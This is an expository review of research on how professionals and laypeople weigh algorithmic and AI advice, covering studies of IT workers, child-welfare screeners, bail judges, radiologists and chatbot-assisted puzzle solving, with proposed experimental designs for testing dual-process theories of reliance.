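Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, analysed a workplace experiment that a large Indian technology company ran with 154 of its IT support workers. The experiment used problems modelled on real ones and was not a record of ordinary work. Most workers had four problems to solve by hand and the same four to solve with a new tool. The tool searched about 7,000 sets of instructions for likely fixes and carried out the one the worker chose. Its first suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time. Workers had four hours, a limit meant to avoid significant time pressure.

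Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The least experienced did worse with it, and those with ten years or more did about the same either way. Both novices and veterans often set a problem aside even though the tool had listed the right fix. The problems novices gave up on took their peers about nine minutes longer than the ones the novices attempted, which suggests that the novices could not judge the tool's suggestions. The veterans gave up on problems that were no harder than the rest. When workers did attempt a problem with the tool, those with more experience succeeded more often, so the veterans seem to have had the skill to use it.

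In interviews, the most experienced workers said they understood how the company's systems depended on one another and felt accountable for any damage. One worried that a fix might take down an important server and said that an inexperienced employee "will never think like that".

Workers can be this cautious even if they judge the tool's accuracy correctly. If a wrong fix does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a worker should not run the suggestions unchecked, even though nine in ten are right. Allen and Choudhury regard the veterans' refusals as aversion because the veterans refused far more often than the tool's accuracy warranted. But the study measured only whether workers solved each problem, not how much harm a wrong fix did. It also could not show whether the veterans distrusted the tool's choice of fix or its ability to carry out the fix.

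Time pressure can also lower reliance when experts are accountable for their decisions. Experts who refuse to act on unchecked advice will reject more of it when they have no time to check, even if they did not doubt it at first. A fall in reliance under a deadline would therefore not by itself confirm intuitive scepticism.

Concern about blame can also make experts follow advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. A judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits another crime, whereas the support workers expected to take the blame for a bad fix themselves. The effect of accountability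 may therefore depend on whether an organisation is harder on people who follow bad advice or on people who ignore good advice.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault let researchers see how professionals treated wrong advice in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the highest-risk cases. The fault made some scores wrong, partly by replacing details of a family's history with zeros. The researchers compared recalculated scores with the ones the screeners had seen.

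The program influenced the screeners. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases that belonged in the highest-risk category, up from 58 per cent before the program, although their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But they did not follow the scores blindly, and so avoided many of the omission errors that falsely low scores could have caused. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others.

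Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the program placed in the highest-risk category, and 57 per cent of those placed there by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. Some decisions to investigate cases with inflated scores may have been commission errors, but not necessarily all, because the recalculated score is only the program's prediction and a screener can have good reason to investigate a family with a low one.

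The screeners may never have realised that any score was wrong. If they decided mainly from the phone call and the family's records, they would have investigated more of the underestimated cases without thinking about the score. The data contain only their final decisions, so researchers cannot tell whether the screeners corrected the program or ignored it. The errors were also fairly easy to work around, because when the program counted a family's history as zero, the screener could still look up the true history in the county's database. A screener also has the caller's account, while a mammogram reader must find a faint abnormality that nobody has pointed out.

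Later investigations tended to support the screeners. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, but to only 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that screeners turned down.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the screeners' access to the original records, time to inspect them and experience of working without a score. The study did not vary any of these, so it cannot show how much each contributed. If time was as important as the researchers believe, a surge of calls would make screeners more vulnerable to wrong scores. Screeners who had always worked with a score might be more vulnerable too.

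### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overruled the algorithm in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases, including more than half of the cases in which it recommended detention.

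Researchers cannot evaluate these overrides by comparing outcomes alone, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court or commit a new offence. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 people, but a judge releases only 90 of them, and 12 of those 90 miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be 12 per cent if none of the ten detained people would have done either, and 22 per cent if all ten would have. Under extreme assumptions like these, Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

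The court's schedule helped them narrow this range. Defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different judges more or less by chance, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show roughly how often the whole group would get into trouble if released. The researchers fitted a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk scale to compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This kept judges from appearing less accurate merely because they were stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

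By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70 per cent of judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

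These judges worked quickly and often disagreed with the algorithm, but for most of them disagreement was not a sign of skill. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition may explain why experience made so little difference. Judges never find out whether the people they detained would have behaved well, which complicates the research and also prevents judges from learning from many of their mistakes.

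The result provides little evidence about time pressure, though. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who worked the same shifts so that their cases would be alike, which also removed any difference between busy and quiet shifts from the comparison.

Overrides have worked better in some businesses. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American car parts chain, where letting people adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average. The adjustments were especially useful for products with little sales history, because the algorithm had less data on them. In another field experiment, loan evaluators added value by overruling an algorithm when its output contained inconsistencies. These people had specific reasons to think the algorithm might be wrong, which most of the judges seem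 to have lacked.

### Tired readers without AI advice

Fatigue may change experts' decisions even without an algorithm. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study of more than 97,000 screening mammograms from 12 offices in Rhode Island. Radiologists with five years' experience or less recalled more women for further images as the day went on. When they read three-dimensional mammograms, which have hundreds of views instead of the usual four, the odds of a recall rose by 11.5 per cent an hour. An increase of that size would raise a 9 per cent recall rate to about 13 per cent after four hours. The researchers found no evidence of a rise among more experienced radiologists.

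Ana Lourenco, one of the researchers, suggests that the work may take less effort for experienced radiologists. If so, reliability weighting would predict that less experienced radiologists rely more on an AI in the afternoon, while experienced ones change little. However, time of day is only a rough measure of fatigue, and afternoon patients may differ from morning ones.

The study also shows how researchers could mistake fatigue for deference. Tired radiologists who recall more women will agree with more of an AI's alarms, even if they never look at the alarms. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how the same radiologists' recall rates change through the day without AI.

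### What a test of workload would need

There is little direct evidence on how a busy shift or a long queue changes experts' reliance on an algorithm. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) notes that research on people working with AI generally leaves out queues and staffing. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined clinicians' tendency to disregard warnings when they receive too many, which is related to but different from judging whether a particular recommendation is right.

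Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, come closer to a suitable method, although they studied how emergency physicians diagnose and treat patients, not how they respond to an algorithm. They used the nearly random matching of patients with physicians, and detailed logs of computer use, to show that mental load influences how physicians divide their attention. Researchers could apply the same approach in a hospital where an AI advises physicians.

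If radiologists accept more of an AI's alerts on busy shifts than on quiet ones, the reason may be different patients rather than time pressure. Suppose that 80 per cent of the alerts are correct on quiet shifts and 90 per cent on busy ones, when more patients are seriously ill. Radiologists who judged every alert correctly would accept those same percentages, and so would seem to defer more under pressure.

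Researchers would therefore need changes in workload unrelated to the patients whose scans they study, such as those caused by a colleague's sudden absence. They would also need a reliable way to establish the correct diagnosis, whether or not the radiologist accepted the alert, and the radiologists' unaided judgements on both busy and quiet shifts. A hospital could collect the unaided judgements by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis.

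## What the findings mean for dual-process theories

Dual-process theory predicts that hurried experts will discount an algorithm's advice only if their intuition is sceptical. The full argument is:

1. Time pressure suppresses deliberation.
2. People who cannot deliberate give their intuitive response.
3. An expert's intuitive response to algorithmic advice is doubt.
4. Therefore, experts under time pressure give the advice less weight than they would with more time.

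The conclusion follows from the premises, so if it is false, at least one premise is false. The conclusion has little support so far. Rosbach and colleagues found the opposite among pathology experts, who gave an AI's estimates more weight when working against a countdown.

### Where the argument could fail

Time pressure may have effects besides suppressing deliberation, or may not suppress it much. The pathologists' countdown limited how long they could see the tissue. If that is why they relied more on the AI, the experiment is a poor test of the dual-process argument. People can also keep deliberating under strain. The engineering students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an aid's advice more thoroughly than they did during the day.

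When people cannot deliberate, they fall back on a different, intuitive response less often than the standard theory implies. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, in which limits on deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent. In a meta-analysis of research on cooperation, such limits raised the share of generous choices by 3.1 per cent on average. If the effect on advice-taking is similarly small, time pressure would barely lower experts' reliance even if their intuition were sceptical, and an experiment with a few dozen experts could easily miss the change. However, a small effect would not explain why the pathologists' reliance rose.

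The assumption that experts' first reaction is doubt has the weakest support. Experts often reject good advice, but so do other people. Kahn and colleagues asked members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft with an AI's help. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. We also can't tell from a rejection whether the doubt came immediately or after some thought. In van Rossum's experiment, time pressure weakened non-experts' aversion to poor AI advice, so their doubt seems to have depended on deliberation.

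### If acceptance is the intuitive response

Dual-process theory is compatible with either a rise or a fall in reliance under time pressure, unless researchers identify the intuitive response before they run the experiment. A defender of the theory can say that accepting advice is intuitive, so hurry should increase reliance, as it did among the pathologists. If their reliance had fallen, the same defender could have said that doubt was intuitive.

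Researchers cannot identify intuitive responses just by seeing which are faster. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive* (2026), a paper on generosity, warns against treating decision time as a direct measure of intuition, because it also depends on how easily people can tell the options apart. A radiologist who accepts an AI's finding in two seconds may have accepted it without thinking, or the scan may have been easy to read.

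The paper also cites evidence that time pressure can amplify an existing bias. If this happens with advice, time pressure would make experts who already trust the advice trust it more and sceptical experts trust it less. These changes would partly cancel out in a group average, so an experiment could find no overall effect even though most participants had changed their behaviour.

How much effort a response takes is a better guide to whether it is the default than how fast it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. This supports the idea that people accept advice to save effort, at least when the suggestion is already in place.

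Considering advice can take effort too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less algorithmic advice when it was harder to process. For users who see themselves as experts, part of the effort is repeatedly deciding whether to trust the system. A busy doctor may therefore find it easiest to keep a figure that the software has already entered in a form, but to ignore a long recommendation that she would have to open and read. Researchers could predict her behaviour by measuring how much work each response takes. But they would then be predicting the effect of the software's design, without needing to assume that experts are intuitively trusting or sceptical.

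### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how AI advice interacts with intuition and deliberation in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that usually takes some thought. Participants with access to AI could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

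In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. The figures for people with the chatbot include the almost half of puzzles on which they chose not to consult it.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time, but it misled fewer of them than that, because many would have reached the same wrong answers alone. If they would have been right 46 per cent of the time without it, about 54 in every 100 would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot would have misled only about 26 of the 80 who followed its wrong advice. The number could be lower still, because people probably consulted the chatbot more often on puzzles they found hard.

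The second experiment added time pressure. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. For 228 participants, each puzzle had a 30-second countdown, while the other 257 had no limit. The 30 seconds included any time spent typing a question to the chatbot and reading its reply. Since each puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it, the limit mainly reduced the time to think. Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot was 46.9 per cent for people with no limit and 32.6 per cent for those with the countdown.

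The table shows how often people in each experiment followed the chatbot after consulting it. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment and condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
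| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. This is hard to reconcile with heuristic acceptance, which predicts an increase. It is also hard to reconcile with reliability weighting, because the hurried participants were much worse at solving the puzzles alone and so had more reason to rely on the chatbot.

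The results do not support intuitive scepticism either. Under time pressure, people followed less of the right advice but almost as much of the wrong advice as they did without it. One possible reason is that the right answers contradicted people's first hunches and the wrong ones matched them. Hurried participants may have kept their hunches, and so appeared to follow the chatbot whenever it gave the same answer. Some may also have opened the chat and then run out of time. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the time limit's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.102).

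The chatbot still helped people under time pressure when it was right. The 315 participants who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles under the countdown when it was set to give right answers and 12.1 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Without a time limit, the figures were 80.0 and 20.4 per cent. Accuracy therefore fell under the countdown by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

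Shaw and Nave also combined their experiments in an analysis that seems to tell a different story. When the chatbot was wrong, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people followed it instead of rejecting it and finding the right answer (odds ratio 3.19, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But this comparison leaves out people who rejected the wrong advice and then gave another wrong answer. The published percentages imply that following rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent. Successful rejections fell from about 18 to 6 per cent, while failed rejections rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. Most of the increase in the odds therefore comes from people who resisted the chatbot but could not solve the puzzle in time. (The 80 per cent is higher than the 72.3 per cent in the table, perhaps because the two analyses treated unanswered puzzles differently.)

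In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and received immediate feedback on each answer. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply more suspicious. Payment gave them a reason to be careful and feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, but the same people received both, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

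### System 3 and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave reject the assumption in dual-process theories that all thinking happens in the brain. They propose a System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They call it cognitive offloading when people use System 3 to support their own reasoning, as they would a calculator, and cognitive surrender when people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They consider surrender broader than automation bias because it is a general readiness to let the AI judge, not only a particular kind of error.

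In an account of the research for a general audience, Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests why people might surrender more readily to an AI than to a human expert. Human experts show uncertainty, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to evaluate the advice. The experiments did not test this idea because they had no human adviser.

The name "System 3" can cause confusion because other psychologists had already used it for a process inside the mind that detects conflicts between intuition and deliberation. More seriously, Shaw and Nave's System 3 describes where an answer comes from but doesn't explain how a person decides to adopt it. That decision still happens in the person's mind and can be quick or slow. Adding a third system therefore doesn't settle whether people intuitively accept or doubt advice.

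The measure of surrender is also indirect. It includes every case in which someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, even if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. If they reject the wrong answer and solve the puzzle, the case counts as offloading, although they may have done all of the useful thinking alone.

The participants were not experts, and they were solving puzzles designed to produce wrong intuitions, so keeping a first impression under time pressure led to mistakes. An experienced pathologist's first impression of a slide is much more likely to be right, so keeping it under time pressure might help her resist bad advice.

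Surrender can also be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. People without the chatbot solved fewer than half of the puzzles, so people with it had good reason to follow its advice if they expected it to be right nine times out of ten. In the first two experiments, they had no feedback to correct that expectation. Their confidence is harder to defend. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence about 12 points higher than people without the chatbot did, but their accuracy was only about five points higher when averaged across puzzles with right and wrong advice.

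### Answering once quickly and once slowly

The two-response method is a more direct way to find out which response comes first. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, under a strict deadline and often while holding something else in memory. They then see the problem again and can think for as long as they like before giving a final answer. The first answer shows what intuition can produce, and any change shows what deliberation adds.

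*Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable* (Jarrett, 2016) describes four experiments by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys. One problem involves a strong person from a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make a technician more likely. In one version, participants had three seconds to give their first answer, and in another they also had to memorise a pattern in a grid.

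About half the time, people gave the wrong answer at first and kept it. In about 10 per cent of cases they corrected a wrong answer after thinking, as the standard theory describes. But in about 30 per cent they were right from the start, so about three-quarters of the people who reached the right answer did so without needing the extra time. They were probably not guessing, because people responded differently to similar problems in which the stereotype and the numbers pointed to the same answer.

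De Neys concludes that many dual-process theories rest on a mistaken assumption he calls exclusivity, which is that intuition cannot produce certain answers. Adults have encountered ideas such as ratios many times at school and in daily life, so they can come to apply them automatically. Intuition can therefore produce either the tempting wrong answer or the correct one.

Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to start deliberating. In the usual account, they start when they notice a conflict between their intuitive answer and a more considered one. But they cannot notice that conflict until they have worked out the considered answer, which already requires deliberation.

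De Neys's solution is that the conflict is between two intuitions. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. If uncertainty rises above a threshold, the person deliberates. Otherwise she answers with the stronger intuition.

De Neys did not develop the model for algorithmic advice, but it can describe a person whose own impression conflicts with a program's answer. Suppose the uncertainty threshold for deliberation is 0.7. A veteran pathologist who has just started using the program might have an impression of strength 0.9 and feel a pull of 0.4 from the program's answer. Her uncertainty is 0.5, so she keeps her own answer without much thought. A trainee might have an impression of strength 0.3 and feel a pull of 0.8 from the program. His uncertainty is also 0.5, but he accepts the program's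 answer.

After years with a program that is nearly always right, the veteran might feel a pull of 0.8 too. Her uncertainty would then be 0.9, high enough to make her stop and think, so a deadline would be more likely to affect her decisions than anyone else's. On this view, practice strengthens both her own impression of the slides and, if she works with a good program, the pull of its advice, so expertise does not make her intuitively sceptical in general.

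Giving a decision-maker more time would not necessarily correct her mistakes, because people also use deliberation to find reasons for an answer they already favour. If she leans towards a program's wrong answer, she may spend the extra seconds justifying it.

The two-response method is limited, as De Neys acknowledges, because no dual-process theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. A critic can therefore always say that people who gave a correct first answer had deliberated a little. De Neys replies that tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged. This evidence makes the objection less likely to be right but cannot rule it out.

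### How the method could test reactions to advice

Researchers could adapt the two-response method to experts who receive algorithmic advice. A pathologist would first study a slide for as long as she liked, so that the deadline would not deprive her of evidence. The AI's verdict would then appear, and she would have about three seconds to accept or reject it with a single key while remembering a pattern. Entering a numerical estimate would take too long. She would then see the slide and the verdict again and make a final decision with no time limit.

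When the AI's verdict conflicts with her own impression, she could respond in four ways:

| Immediate response | Considered response | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the advice | Accepts it | Resistance came first and deliberation overcame it |
| Accepts the advice | Rejects it | Acceptance came first and deliberation overcame it |
| Rejects the advice | Rejects it | She needed no deliberation to resist |
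| Accepts the advice | Accepts it | She needed no deliberation to accept |

If experts' intuition is sceptical, they should switch from rejecting advice to accepting it more often than the reverse. The experiment should include both right and wrong advice, because quick rejection is a sign of skill only if experts reject a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right.

An immediate rejection could also mean that the pathologist was attached to her own answer and had no particular doubts about algorithms. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that the same verdicts came from a colleague. They would also need a version that showed the AI's verdict from the start, as many workplaces do.

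### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Experimenters can also test the theory by encouraging deliberation instead of suppressing it. A common method is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Extra thought should make people more receptive to advice if their first reaction is doubt, and help them catch wrong advice if their first reaction is acceptance.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people from Spain, mostly without legal expertise, read witness statements and rate defendants' probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave correct assessments in the first two cases and an incorrect one in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before confirming or changing the AI's assessment, and the other half gave it afterwards.

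In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of the people who judged first gave the right answer before they saw its advice. Among those who saw the advice first, 37 per cent were right when they gave their own judgement. After the people who had judged first saw the advice, their share of right answers fell to 43 per cent, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34 per cent at the same step.

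Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 fully adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. When the AI contradicted clear statements, many people seem to have compromised.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of which had wrong advice. Judging first again protected people's own judgements from that advice. When the statements pointed to innocence, those who had not yet seen the wrong advice rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. But after both groups had seen the advice, almost the same share of each got all three of those cases right (31 and 30 per cent).

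Judging first worked better for trainee teachers. In a 2026 trial at a Chinese university, 240 trainees considered classroom scenarios, some without AI and some with AI recommendations, which were sometimes misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, those who had recorded their own judgement first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason for it, and 60 per cent lower odds of copying the recommendation completely. They did slightly worse with good recommendations, but the difference could be due to chance. The trainees had some relevant knowledge, which may have given them more grounds for defending their own judgement than the people who judged invented crimes had, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

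People who judge first may also use AI more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall probability puzzle. Participants who could try each puzzle before getting help from ChatGPT scored 66.7 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for those who had its help from the start and 33.0 per cent for those without it. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment did not test whether people resist bad advice.

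Hussein Keke and colleagues interpret the result as a shift from intuition to deliberation. But the group that could answer before getting help scored only 38.5 per cent on its first attempt, not much more than people without ChatGPT scored. It then used about twice as many of the available prompts as the group with immediate help (1.33 versus 0.63 per person). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from consulting a reliable adviser more often, whether or not people also thought harder.

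When people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, they spend longer on it and can examine it without that answer steering their attention. They also have an answer of their own that they may be reluctant to abandon, and any disagreement with the AI is obvious. Any of these effects could reduce commission errors, but only some involve more deliberation about the advice. A person who refuses to change a recorded answer may be thinking less, and would also reject good advice. In a face-matching experiment, showing the advice separately from the person's first judgement reduced over-reliance but made people fail to benefit from some correct advice.

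Researchers could isolate the effect of deliberation by giving one group the same extra time with the case without asking them to record a judgement. If that group resisted wrong advice as well as the group that did record one, recording a judgement would not be essential.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people encourages care but doesn't change the order in which they see the evidence and the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI that was almost always wrong.

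In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI, but only 6 per cent with it. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people with AI answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 27.5 per cent correctly. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In one of the three, the researchers reminded these participants of the payment before every question. Among people with AI, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, raised accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent and increased how often they declined to answer from 2 to 8 per cent. But people without AI who were paid the same way declined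 41 per cent of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know how unreliable it was. Under these payments, answering is profitable whenever a person has a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they believed that rating, they were right to answer. Their mistake was to trust the AI so much, and they had little information showing that they shouldn't.

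In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and payment still raised accuracy from 7 to 14 per cent, so its effect is not just that people ask for less advice. Accuracy among people without AI stayed at 27 per cent, so payment does not seem to have made participants better at remembering films. Paid participants were more willing to overrule the AI, perhaps because they trusted it less or because a wrong answer now had a cost. Some could have looked for the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but that should have helped people without AI too.

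Marcoccia and colleagues don't establish why people decline less often. People may trust the AI, a ready-made answer may make committing feel less risky, or the answer's fluency may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would normally make them pause. Payment could affect any of these, but it doesn't reliably make people better at using advice. In another set of experiments, financial incentives tended to make people slower without noticeably improving their decisions. Experts might benefit more from the extra time because their greater knowledge could help them spot errors, but these experiments did not test working professionals.
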